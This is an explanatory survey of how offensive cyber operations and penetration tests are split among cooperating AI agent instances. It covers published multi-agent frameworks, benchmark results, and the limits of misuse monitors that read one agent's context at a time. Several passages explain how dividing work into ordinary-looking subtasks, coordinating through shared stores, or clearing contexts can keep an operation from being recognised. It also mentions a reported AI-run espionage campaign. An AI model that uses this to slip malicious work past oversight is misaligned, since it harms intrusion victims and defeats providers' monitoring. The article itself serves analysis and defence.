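# Division of labor among cooperating AI instances in offensive cyber operations

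## Background: cyber operations, AI instances and monitors

An offensive cyber operation is an attempt to get into other people's computer systems to spy, steal or do damage. Human teams have long split this work among specialists. AI language models can now do much of it, and one person can set many copies of the same model to work together. For example, one copy might map the target's network while another tests it for weaknesses and a third sorts the stolen files. The copies may be part of one program that assigns the tasks, or they may run in separate conversations under separate accounts.

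This division of labor matters to AI safety because the companies that offer the models monitor them for misuse, and each copy may do only a small, ordinary-looking part of an operation. Whether a monitor that reads one copy's work at a time can recognize the whole operation depends on how intrusions proceed, how AI agents pass work to one another, and what kinds of mistakes monitors make.

### The phases of an intrusion

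Most intrusions pass through similar phases, though seldom in a neat order. In reconnaissance, attackers gather information about the target, such as which machines it runs and who works there. In initial access, they get into the network. Exploitation means using a flaw in software or its settings to do something the owner did not allow, and attackers may need it both to get in and to go further. In lateral movement, they move from the first machine to the ones that matter. In collection, they gather the data they came for, and in exfiltration, they copy it out of the network.

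The common vocabulary for cyber operations is ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior that MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, compiles from real incidents. MITRE's *Get Started* defines a tactic as the reason for an action (such as getting in or stealing passwords) and a technique as the way an attacker goes about it. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Five of the six phases above match ATT&CK tactics. The sixth, exploitation, appears among the techniques because it serves several ends.

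Investigators can also use the catalog to see where AI already helps attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber work between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. The sample is selective because it includes only accounts whose activity the investigators knew in enough detail to classify. Within it, activity shifted toward live intrusions. Tool development fell by 12% from the first half-year to the second, while account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%.

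Counting the techniques used in an attack doesn't show how the work was divided. Guru and colleagues gave their highest possible risk score to the attackers behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, yet those attackers used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The attackers stood out because their software let the model chain the stages of the attack together by itself, which had no entry in the version of ATT&CK then in force. MITRE has since added techniques that concern AI, but a list of techniques still records only what happened to a target, leaving out how many agents took part and who directed them.

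### Penetration tests and attacks

Organizations also pay specialists for penetration tests, in which the specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission so that the owner can fix the weaknesses before somebody else finds them. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines such a test as one in which testers use the same tools and techniques as an adversary might. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar definition, which includes real attacks on real systems and data.

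An authorized penetration test differs from a real intrusion mostly in what happens around the technical work. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The discovery and attack phases resemble those of any intrusion. Before any testing begins, the parties agree on rules, set goals and document management's approval. At the end, the testers hand over a report. They also take care to limit harm, although even experienced testers cannot rule out damaging the systems.

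In law, too, authorization helps determine whether the same actions are a crime or ordinary paid work. Under section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offense by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The intent need not concern any particular computer or file.

A user can claim to be an approved tester or paste in a letter of approval, but anyone who sees only the conversation cannot tell whether the claim is true. Refusing every such request would take the tools away from defenders, who need the same scans and the same proofs that a weakness is real. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now routes the riskier dual-use requests, which both attackers and defenders have reason to make, through a verification program for defensive practitioners. The decision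 then depends partly on who the user is, not only on what they ask. This helps honest testers, but it cannot guarantee that a verified user, or someone who has stolen that user's password, will stay within the permission.

### Models, instances and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text so that it can interpret and produce language and computer code. The trained model is in effect a very large file of numbers, and its operator can run many copies at once. Each running copy is an instance. Instances of one model have the same training and abilities but differ in their context. Context is the text available to an instance at a given moment, including its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its actions so far.

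A session is one continuous conversation or run. A new session starts with an empty context, so nothing carries over from earlier sessions unless the surrounding software stores it and feeds it back in. Many systems do this, for example with a database of earlier findings.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, read the result and act again instead of stopping after one answer. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the agent takes in the current state (such as a scanner's output), chooses an action, carries it out and reasons about the result before choosing the next one. Their review of 100 papers found that researchers use "agent" inconsistently, for a single model with tools in some papers and for a whole team with planners and critics in others. The narrow sense is more useful for working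 out who did what, because it ties each agent to one loop and one context.

In a team, an orchestrator splits the goal into tasks, hands them out and combines the results. The orchestrator may be an agent or an ordinary program. A subagent is an agent that receives one of those tasks. The agent framework is the software around the models that gives them roles, tools and memory and carries results between them.

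Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the manual for one such framework, shows how little the members of a team may share. A subagent normally starts with a fresh context. It receives its own instructions, the orchestrator's task description, a list of tools and any standing notes about the project. It does not receive the orchestrator's instructions, conversation or results from earlier actions, and it returns only its final message. A subagent assigned to list the services on one machine therefore has no information about the list's purpose unless the orchestrator included it. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

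Some teams need no central manager. In Anthropic's agent teams, which it offers alongside subagents, members message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list. These methods are not specific to hacking. By March 2026, coding tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others had subagent features (Willison, 2026), and the penetration-testing frameworks that researchers publish use the same building blocks.

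The widest unit is the campaign, which includes all the sessions, agents and accounts that serve one offensive goal. It may consist of one agent in one long session or of many agents under many accounts.

### Why use several copies of one model

Identical copies of a model have the same skills, but one benefit of dividing work among them is that each has its own context, so together they can handle more text. In the web-research tool that Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described in June 2025, a context could hold 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The system cut any text beyond that limit, so the lead agent first saved its plan elsewhere. Contexts have since grown, and the settings in Anthropic's current framework go up to a million tokens, but a larger context solves only part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the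 company's coding agent, a long session becomes less reliable as logs and command output bury the useful information. Scans of a large network produce a lot of such output, but a subagent can read all of it and return a paragraph.

Copies also save time, because independent tasks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. In the 2025 research tool, running agents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Each copy can have its own permissions, so a developer can let a subagent that reviews documents read files but not change them. The members of a team can run on different models, so a cheaper one can do routine work while a stronger one plans.

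The alternative to a team is a single agent that takes many steps. It keeps all its work in one context, so later steps can use details from earlier ones until the context fills up. A team loses some of that continuity but has more capacity. On an internal test of research tasks, Anthropic found that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Much of the advantage seems to come from using more tokens. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, and teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. These results come from mid-2025 models looking things up on the web, so they are a poor guide to how 2026 models perform inside a network.

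Anthropic also found that teams are poorly suited to tasks that depend closely on each other or require every agent to have the same context. In an intrusion, reconnaissance of a thousand machines splits into a thousand nearly independent jobs, but breaking in is often harder to divide. NIST notes that most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would, and an agent can only combine weaknesses it knows about. Poor delegation also wastes effort. When an early version of the research tool sent out subagents with a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

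A single agent leaves one long log, while a team leaves many shorter ones that somebody has to join to see the whole operation. This can be easy within one framework. In Anthropic's, for example, messages from a subagent carry an identifier for the call that started it. Agents that run under separate accounts, or on models from different companies, have no such built-in identifier linking their logs.

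### Monitors and their errors

A provider, the company that runs a model for its customers, can check what those customers and their agents do with it. The monitor may be another language model that reads the text, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden), or a probe, which looks for telltale patterns in the model's internal calculations. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic uses classifiers and probes alongside human investigators. On its most capable models, Anthropic immediately blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, and it bans accounts that break its rules. A provider can monitor only the models it runs, so it cannot watch attackers who download a model with public weights and run it on their own machines.

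Monitors also differ in scope. A single-context monitor evaluates one agent's context at a time and retains no information about the others. Cross-agent oversight is any monitoring, record-keeping or control that covers several agents, sessions or accounts together. A provider can use both. Anthropic blocks individual requests, while Guru and colleagues scored each banned account's risk using its activity across the company's chat site, coding tool and API.

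Every monitor misses some attacks and flags some harmless work. Suppose, for example, that a provider handles 10,050 sessions in a day, of which 50 are attacks. Its monitor flags 40 of the attacks and 100 of the 10,000 harmless sessions.

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor flags: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags: 100 / 10,000 = 1%.
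- Precision is the share of its flags that are real attacks: 40 / (40 + 100), or about 29%.

Most of the monitor's flags are wrong, even though it flags only one harmless session in a hundred, because harmless sessions far outnumber attacks. If there had been 5 attacks that day instead of 50, and the monitor had flagged 4 of them, recall and the false-positive rate would have stayed the same, but precision would have fallen to 4 / 104, or about 4%. A provider that banned every flagged account would then ban mostly innocent customers, and penetration testers would probably be among the first banned. The provider could require stronger evidence before flagging a session, but it would then miss more attacks.

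The results also depend on whether sessions or campaigns are counted. Suppose the 50 attack sessions belong to five campaigns of ten sessions each. A monitor that flagged only one session from each campaign would have a recall of 10% by session and 100% by campaign. The campaign figure is useful only if someone uses each flag to find the other nine sessions in that campaign.

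## Ways of dividing the work in published penetration-testing systems

How much of an operation shows up in any one session depends on how the team's designers split the work. Published penetration-testing systems use four main arrangements:

- Division by phase: one agent gathers information about the target, another looks for weaknesses and another exploits them.
- Planner, executor and evaluator: one agent decides what to do, another does it and another judges the result.
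- Division by technical specialty: each agent handles one kind of flaw.
- Division by target: agents with the same abilities work in parallel on different machines.

Many systems combine these divisions. For example, a team may have one role for each phase, with a planner and an executor inside each role. Coordination is separate from how the work is divided. Under central direction, an orchestrator or a fixed sequence determines which agent does what. With shared memory, agents read from and write to a common store and use what they find there to guide their next steps.

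These designs are freely available. The open-source tool PentAGI delegates research, coding and infrastructure work to different specialist agents, while BlacksmithAI, also open source, gives the stages of a test to separate agents under an orchestrator. Many research groups have also released their code. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source frameworks side by side in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, an analysis of how such systems work.

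### Division by phase

VulnBot (Kong, Hu and colleagues, January 2025) passes a penetration test from one role to the next, as a human team might. To find out why models failed when working alone, Kong, Hu and colleagues first classified 203 failures by two openly available Llama models on practice targets. They attributed 86 of these (42%) to lost context. In the exploitation phase, for example, the models often lost information about machines they had already scanned. Those models had context windows of 128,000 tokens, and Peng and colleagues report that newer models have eased the problem.

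VulnBot has separate roles for reconnaissance, scanning (looking for weaknesses in whatever reconnaissance found) and exploitation. The testing guide its designers followed also has phases for keeping access and writing a report, but they cut the five phases to three because information tended to get lost between phases.

Each phase's plan is a task graph. Each node is a task, and an edge from task A to task B means that A must finish before B can start. The graph is acyclic, so no task can wait, directly or indirectly, for itself. In one of the designers' examples, the first task is to log in to a practice machine. Two further tasks, which examine its folders and its running programs, depend on the login but not on each other. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that a planner can run such independent tasks in parallel. Each node also stores the task's result and whether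 it succeeded.

Within a phase, a planner picks the next task, a generator turns it into a command, and an executor runs the command and returns the output. If the output is longer than 8,000 characters, a model first extracts the important parts. The planner then judges whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the planner writes a revised list of tasks, and a merging step carries over everything the team has already completed. At the end of the phase, a summarizer describes, in ordinary language, the results of the successful tasks and any access the team has gained. The next phase's planner starts from that summary.

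xOffense keeps this structure but runs it on a much smaller model. Phung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xOffense*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on examples of penetration testing. In their setup its context holds only 16,384 tokens, so the system reads long outputs in pieces and keeps a running memory of fixed length. Between phases, one component collects the instruction, command and result of every finished task, and the model condenses them for the next planner. When a task fails, the orchestrator searches a store of earlier successes and reference material for similar cases before it rewrites the task. The team runs on its owner's hardware, out of reach of any provider's monitors.

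An older system, PentestAgent, dates from 2024 and passes information through databases instead of summaries. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PentestAgent*, describe four agents:

- The reconnaissance agent examines the target and stores a description of it.
- The search agent reads which services the target runs, looks online for their known weaknesses and for ways to exploit them, and stores both.
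- The planning agent matches this material to the target and decides what to try, and in what order.
- The execution agent makes the attempts. It looks up missing details in the database, tries to correct errors and saves a history from which the system can produce a report.

The search agent never interacts with the target. Its context contains a list of software and a series of web searches, much like that of an agent helping an administrator decide which updates to install.

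Gaining access to one machine often reveals others that the team did not know about. Peng and colleagues note that testers then need to go back to reconnaissance, which systems with a strictly fixed order of phases cannot easily do. Some later designs add rules for returning to an earlier phase. RefPentester, for example, has seven phases and can jump between them depending on the last result.

### An authorized laboratory test, role by role

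Suppose a company sets up an isolated machine with known weaknesses and authorizes a team with VulnBot's design to test it. The table shows what kind of information each role receives and passes on.

| Role | Receives | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A description of the test and the target's address | A summary of the services and software versions on the machine |
| Scanning | A description of its own phase and the reconnaissance summary | A summary of likely weaknesses and where they are |
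| Exploitation | A description of its own phase, the scanning summary and a note of any access already gained | Which weaknesses proved real, and what access they gave |
| The human tester | The results of all three phases | A report to the machine's owner |

During scanning, a check fails because a service stops responding. The scanning planner marks the task as failed, keeps the finished ones and plans a different check. If that also fails, the failures may never reach the exploitation role, because the summarizer passes on only the results of successful tasks. The exploitation role cannot tell from the summary alone whether the team found a service sound or failed to check it.

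Mistakes can also pass from one role to the next. If the reconnaissance summary gives the wrong version of a program, the scanning role will look for the wrong weaknesses, and it has no original output to check the summary against. Peng and colleagues warn that frequent communication between agents loses information and that a summarizer can make this worse.

The three AI roles also differ in how suspicious they would look to a monitor. The reconnaissance role takes an inventory of a machine, which administrators routinely do, while the exploitation role openly tries to break in. A monitor could not tell from either role's activity whether the owner had agreed, and the task graph has no field for authorization.

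### Planner, executor and evaluator

The same function goes by different names in different systems. The component that plans is a "Reasoning Module" in PentestGPT, an early assistant for human testers, and a "MasterAgent" in a system called PTfusion. Peng and colleagues therefore classify roles by what they do. Nearly all the systems they reviewed have three general functions:

- Planning turns the goal into steps and keeps track of overall progress.
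- Execution uses the tools and deals with the target.
- Summarization shortens long outputs and histories so that they fit into a context.

Only some systems have agents for four more specialized functions:

- Reconnaissance maps the target.
- Retrieval looks up outside knowledge.
- Orchestration chooses which agent works next.
- Feedback judges results and suggests changes.

Functions and agents do not match one to one, so a diagram of a system's functions may show more or fewer boxes than the system has agents. VulnBot's planner both plans and gives feedback, and the executor in a system called cochise summarizes its own results.

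Separating planning from execution keeps technical detail away from the component that tracks the goal. A planner seldom uses tools itself, and an executor needs little information beyond its current task. Most of the systems that Peng and colleagues list leave evaluation to the planner. BreachSeek has a separate evaluator that examines each result and recommends changes to the planner, which gives the system a second chance to detect a failing plan.

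*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact version of this arrangement, a cycle of three modules that use a language model. The first module chooses the stage (reconnaissance, exploitation or exfiltration), or stops if the team has reached its goal. The second writes a command for that stage. The third condenses the output, labels it a success or a failure and suggests what to do next.

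Two other components support the cycle. One compares each name the language model gives with a list of 3,253 valid ones and substitutes the closest match, because models sometimes invent plausible names for things that do not exist in the software they use. The other keeps a short log with the attempt number, the command and whether it worked. The designers tried storing full transcripts but found them noisy and expensive. They keep no log for reconnaissance, because that stage always succeeded in their tests.

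Unlike VulnBot, APT-Agent has no long plan to revise when a command fails. It adds the log of failed attempts to its next request for a command, and the model tries something else. This may be enough for its designers' test, which covered seven services on one deliberately vulnerable machine. A log that records only whether each command worked would be less useful in a large network, where the team also needs to remember what it learned from each attempt.

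Peng and colleagues distinguish two responses to failure. With execution-level feedback, an agent corrects and repeats the same task, for example after an error message. With planning-level feedback, the team changes what it is trying to do. A team that has only execution-level feedback can spend a long time refining an approach that cannot work.

The form of the plan limits how far the team can change course. In a tree, each branch is a possible route to the goal, and after a failure the planner returns to the last fork and takes another branch, but information found on one branch does not easily reach the others. A graph can join separate routes and let independent tasks run at the same time. However, PTfusion's agents could get stuck repeating the same check after a tool failed, and a false finding in the graph can mislead all later planning. CHECKMATE hands part of the job to a conventional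 planning program, which uses each action's stated preconditions and effects to work out logically which sequences are possible.

### Division by technical specialty

A team of specialists suits a target that may have many different kinds of flaw. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, HPTSA, which was designed to exploit website flaws without first receiving a description of them. Earlier work had shown that a single agent had difficulty switching to another type of flaw after starting on one.

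HPTSA has three levels. A planner explores the website and decides which pages to examine and what kinds of flaw to look for. It passes these instructions to a team manager, which chooses among six experts. Four each specialize in one class of web flaw, one works with an automated scanner, and one is a generalist.

In the main experiment, the experts all ran on GPT-4. Their expertise came from their instructions, tools and five or six documents about their subject, not from different training.

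After reviewing earlier runs, the manager can send the same expert back with more detailed instructions or choose another. In one test, on an isolated copy of a program for managing websites, the manager first gave an expert a general instruction to look for its type of flaw. The expert's first run stopped early with a list of ideas, its second found a flaw other than the one the researchers had in mind, and its third found the right one. An expert in database flaws then tried three times and found nothing. The manager gave the next expert a narrower assignment focused on the site's menus. The database expert's runs alone would not have shown that the team was succeeding.

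*PenForge* (2026) describes a system that creates specialists during the test, rather than relying on a team its designers chose in advance. A "Meta-Planner" first explores the target and ranks the kinds of flaw it is likely to have. The planner then builds an expert for the most promising kind, with background knowledge about the flaw and the target. If the expert fails, the system builds another and tries again. An investigator could not list the team's roles beforehand, because they depend on what the planner finds.

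### Division by target

Large networks suit a simpler arrangement, in which agents do the same kind of work on different machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried this on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The university had approved the test, its IT staff monitored the network, and a researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them.

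ARTEMIS has a supervisor, subagents and a triage module. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor starts a subagent to investigate that target in the background and continues with the rest of the network. A separate component writes the instructions for each subagent. Up to eight subagents worked at once, with an average of 2.82. The triage module checks that each reported weakness is relevant and reproducible, which reduces duplicates and false alarms.

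Working in parallel means fewer leads get forgotten. One of the human professionals in the same study noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. However, ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on. It reported minor configuration errors in a remote-access product and missed a much more serious flaw that 80% of the human testers found. It missed the flaw partly because it could not easily operate a graphical interface.

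ARTEMIS is not a pure case, since its subagents receive tailored instructions and one of the two versions ran on a mixture of models. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, come closer. They tested an attacking agent on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate those of real organizations. The attacker came in three versions with the same tools:

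- In the single version, one agent did everything.
- In the multi-agent version, a primary agent started others that worked in parallel with isolated contexts.
- In the team version, the agents that the primary agent started also shared a communication channel.

The primary agent, not the researchers, decided how many other agents to create. The researchers chose the team version for their later experiments on military-grade ranges because it could coordinate work across different parts of the network. When agents have isolated contexts, one agent can't use a password that another found on a different machine unless the primary agent passes it on.

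This study divided the work by target most clearly on the defending side. In one setup, each machine had its own defending agent, which didn't coordinate with the others. In another, a single agent had access to all the machines and applied the same security policy to each.

### Central direction and shared memory

The attacking agents on the cyber ranges had the same tools whether or not they could communicate, which shows that dividing work and coordinating it are separate design choices. Most of the systems above have some central direction, which Peng and colleagues divide into two forms. On a predefined path, the designers fix the order in which the agents work, as in VulnBot. On an allocated path, one agent decides during the test which agent works next, as HPTSA's manager does. A predefined path makes a team more predictable, but without checks an early error compounds. An allocating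 agent can adapt to surprises, but it has to process the whole team's results, and if it hallucinates, it can mislead the other agents.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, defines a "blackboard" as a shared data structure that all agents can read and write. Penetration-testing systems often have a similar store, but a planner still decides which agent works next. In *ALIoTh* (2026), a system for testing internet-connected devices, the executors write their results into a shared report, and the planner reads it before assigning more work. The system in *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) stores its findings in a knowledge graph of the target, and a memory agent selects the parts that the planner needs. PentestAgent uses databases to pass information between agents that run in a fixed order.

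In a fully decentralized team, nobody assigns tasks. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to a framework for security agents, calls this a swarm, in which agents share tasks and take on responsibilities themselves. A shared task list, like the one in Anthropic's agent teams, would be enough to organize a swarm. An agent could take the next unexamined machine on the list, mark it as taken and later add its findings, and the others could adjust their work without exchanging messages.

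Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, a term they first used for how termites build nests. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) applies the term to AI agents and defines it as coordination through the traces that actions leave in a shared medium. The medium may be something not intended for communication, such as a cache or a folder of temporary files.

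Where investigators should look depends on where the agents coordinate. An orchestrator's context usually contains the goal, the assignments and the results, so a monitor that reads only that context has a fair chance of recognizing the operation. A team that coordinates through a shared store may have no such context. Each agent's context contains only the parts of the store it has read, so the fullest account is in the store itself. Direct delegation between agents is also hard to trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a failure may pass through several agents before it is noticed, and recommends giving each task an identifier that it keeps through every handover.

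### What counts as a team?

Researchers disagree about which of these systems are multi-agent. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) classifies ARACNE and AutoAttacker as single agents and Incalmo as a multi-agent system. Peng and colleagues classify all three the opposite way.

The disagreement comes from what each group counts. ARACNE and AutoAttacker use a language model in several roles, including planner and summarizer. Peng and colleagues count each role as an agent if it has its own context and the authority to make decisions, while Rahul Dev T Y and Nath see one reasoning process with several steps. For Incalmo, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath count separate services for planning, modeling the network and finding attack routes. Peng and colleagues see one model that outputs intended steps, plus software that translates those steps into actions.

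Suppose one model receives three role prompts in turn, as planner, executor and evaluator. If all three prompts go into the same conversation, this is one agent with one context, and the evaluator can read everything the planner wrote. The roles may improve the work, but a monitor that reads the whole conversation can still see all of it.

If each role instead starts with an empty context, receives only a summary, and can choose its own actions, there are three agents, even though they share the same model weights and work one after another. The executor may not know the goal, and the evaluator may never see the plan. VulnBot's phases count as separate agents by this test because each has its own planner and begins with a summary of the previous phase.

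APT-Agent falls between a single agent and a team of agents. Its designers compare it to a human team in which some people set the strategy and others carry it out. However, one of its three modules selects the stage, another writes the commands and the third interprets the output, so none completes the loop of acting, reading the result and acting again by itself. Under the strict definition of an agent, APT-Agent is therefore one agent made of several model calls. Yet each call may show only part of the operation, so a monitor that reads the calls separately faces much the same problem as one that reads the members of a team separately.

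The number of separate contexts, and what each contains, is therefore a more reliable guide for oversight than the number of agents. Components that are ordinary software add no contexts. Most of VulnBot's executor, for instance, is a program that runs commands and returns their output.

A single agent can also spread its work over many contexts. ARTEMIS keeps going for hours by summarizing its progress, clearing its context and resuming where it left off. A monitor that checks each context separately would treat this as a series of short jobs instead of one long operation.

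## Whether a team of agents does better than one

How often a monitor will meet a team depends partly on whether teams work better than single agents. Arguments for teams often run three claims together:

- Specialized roles raise success: a planner, an executor and an evaluator succeed more often than one agent doing all three jobs.
- Teams extend a model's reach: several agents can do things that one agent on the same model cannot do at all.
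- Parallel agents save time.

A team of agents could do better than a single agent in one way but not in others. It might be more reliable but slower, or it might finish sooner without solving anything that a single agent couldn't solve eventually.

### Making the comparison fair

A fair test would give a single agent and a team the same model, tools, tasks and budget, so that the only difference is whether the work is divided. Published comparisons usually change something else too. If the team runs on a newer model, for example, nobody can tell whether the model or the teamwork made the difference.

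Unequal budgets cause a similar problem. Three agents may use three times as many tokens as one, and a single agent given that many tokens could have kept going or tried again. In Anthropic's tests of web research, token use explained most of the variation in performance. Peng and colleagues ran their 13 frameworks on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but mostly kept each framework's default round limit, so the budgets still differed.

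The results also depend on how researchers count successes. If an agent solves a task in one of three attempts, its average success rate is 33%, but it scores 100% if researchers count only the best attempt. The average measures how reliably the agent solves the task, while the best of three is closer to a measure of whether it can solve the task at all.

Finally, the model may have seen the test during training. Many tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string called a flag, and published solutions to old challenges can end up in training data. Peng and colleagues cite research on an older set of challenges in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet often invented the target's responses instead of interacting with it. This affected 38.4% of its attempts, and the rate of leaked solutions was 14.1%. Contamination can raise the scores of single agents and teams alike,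 but it can also hide a team's advantage, because an agent that has memorized the answer doesn't need a planner.

The security company XBOW tried to avoid this problem by commissioning original challenges and keeping them private until it released them. Three of the four comparisons below use some or all of its 104 web challenges, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate challenges. Exercises on a single website also give little evidence of how teams perform in a network of thousands of machines.

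### Specialized roles and reliability

The experiment that came closest to changing only the roles is by Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. They chose 30 of the XBOW challenges, covering 14 kinds of flaw, and solved them by hand so that they could see where the agents went wrong. They then built three designs with the same tools:

- A single executor explores the target, makes a plan and carries it out.
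- An executor works with an evaluator, which scores the reasoning behind each action before it runs and can send it back up to three times.
- A full team adds a planner with a reconnaissance component. The planner explores the target first and gives its plan to both the executor and the evaluator.

Each design tried every challenge three times, with at most 50 steps per attempt. These are the results with GPT-5:

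| Design | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved all three times | Successful attempts (of 90) | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 | 337 seconds |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 | 799 seconds |
| Full team | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 | 926 seconds |

Roles made the agents more consistent. The single executor solved seven challenges on some attempts but not others, while the full team was inconsistent on only three. The improvement therefore comes from a handful of challenges and might be larger or smaller on another set of 30.

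The planner seems to have helped by keeping the executor on track. In one failed attempt, the single executor found a promising weakness by step 31 but abandoned it and spent most of its remaining steps searching the site's image files. The evaluator was less useful without a plan, because it judged each action in isolation and couldn't assess the approach as a whole.

The team also cost less because it gave up sooner when it was failing. In failed attempts, the full team stopped after about 40 steps on average, while the single executor often continued to the 50-step limit. Successful attempts took about 11 steps on average under every design.

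Bouchari and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that could start subagents but rarely did, on the same challenges. It too solved 19, but with only one attempt at each challenge. In a single round of attempts, the executor solved 15 on average and the full team about 17.7. Claude Code ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, and cost more per challenge ($1.26), so the comparison doesn't establish which design is better. It does show that a general-purpose agent can match a team designed for the job.

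Peng and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. Three single-agent designs ranked among the top six of their 13 frameworks on easy and medium tasks. Two ordinary coding agents with short instructions, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69, better than most of the specialized frameworks. More than 15 researchers reviewed over 1,500 logs from the experiments and concluded that good memory management mattered more than complexity. Poor memory management lowered the performance of several teams of agents.

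Adding a component can make a system worse. Peng and colleagues removed the stores of reference material from six frameworks, and three improved significantly. One of them, Cruiser, went from 42 to 57. The material often did not match the target, so the agents pursued the wrong flaws. An agent assigned to look things up can mislead a team in the same way.

Teams did have an advantage on hard tasks, where most of them used fewer tokens per call than single agents did. A single agent's context grows as it works, and the model reprocesses that context at each call. Dividing the work by role keeps each agent's context shorter.

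Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, asked whether such advantages persist as models improve. They ran five existing systems on several models and counted the best of three attempts. The table shows the share of the 104 XBOW challenges that each system solved with an older and a newer model.

| System | Design | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
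| PentestGPT | Assistant for a human tester | 27% | 42% |
| AutoPT | Single agent | 28% | 40% |
| PentestAgent | Team | 34% | 49% |
| VulnBot | Team | 39% | 45% |
| Cochise | Team specialized in Windows company networks | 34% | 43% |

The best system solved 44% more challenges than the worst when both used GPT-4o, and 22.5% more when both used GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that separate roles are mostly a workaround for the weaknesses of older models, which had trouble following long instructions.

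Deng and colleagues' numbers support a more modest conclusion. The gap shrank only from 12 to 9 percentage points, and all three teams still beat the single agent with GPT-5. On a second test, with 13 practice machines, they report that the gap between systems narrowed from two machines to one. That is true only if Cochise is excluded, because it stayed at four machines while the others rose to seven or eight.

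It is also unclear how much of the teams' lead came from having several agents, because the systems differ in their tools and reference material as well. When Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the documentation it lacked for its tools, without adding any new roles, its score rose from 27% to 38%. That gain is almost as large as the gap between the worst and best systems on GPT-4o.

Communication between agents may also improve performance. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on their own, as well as three modular systems, which divide the work among components. They then added five functions to the modular systems: shared memory, messaging between agents, checks against unnecessary actions, replanning after failures and live monitoring of the network.

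Before the additions, AutoAttacker completed 25.9% of its subtasks, PentestGPT 41.2% and PenHeal 52.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute gains of 15.6, 16.2 and 11.8 percentage points, respectively, to messaging. Replanning helped AutoAttacker and PenHeal more than messaging did, with gains of 27.1 and 20.3 points.

These figures are a poor guide to how much messaging alone contributes. For each of the three systems, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. That would be very unlikely if Huang and colleagues had measured each function separately, especially since shared memory and messaging solve overlapping problems. They may have added the functions one after another, in which case each gain depends on the order, or divided a total gain among them.

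People also helped some systems much more than others during the tests. Across all the tasks, they intervened 49 times for AutoAttacker, 23 times for GPT-4 alone and 5 times for PenHeal.

Even if the gain from messaging is real, it doesn't show that a team does better than a single agent. Messaging fixes a problem that dividing the work creates, such as an exploitation component never receiving the results of reconnaissance, which a single agent already has in its context. Huang and colleagues conclude that success depends less on whether a system is single or modular than on whether it can remember, coordinate and recover from errors.

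### What a team can do that one agent cannot

There is moderate evidence that roles improve reliability, but weaker evidence that they let a model do something it otherwise couldn't. In the experiment by Bouchari and colleagues, the full team solved no more challenges than the single executor, given three attempts at each. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The single executor solved 9 challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5.

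The team's planner identified the right flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the team solved 19 of those. The planner missed the flaw in the other seven. Some of the missed flaws were in the website's logic, such as a process that users could abuse, but the agents kept looking for common technical errors. Adding more copies of the same model may not help much in such cases, because they have the same training and are likely to overlook the same things.

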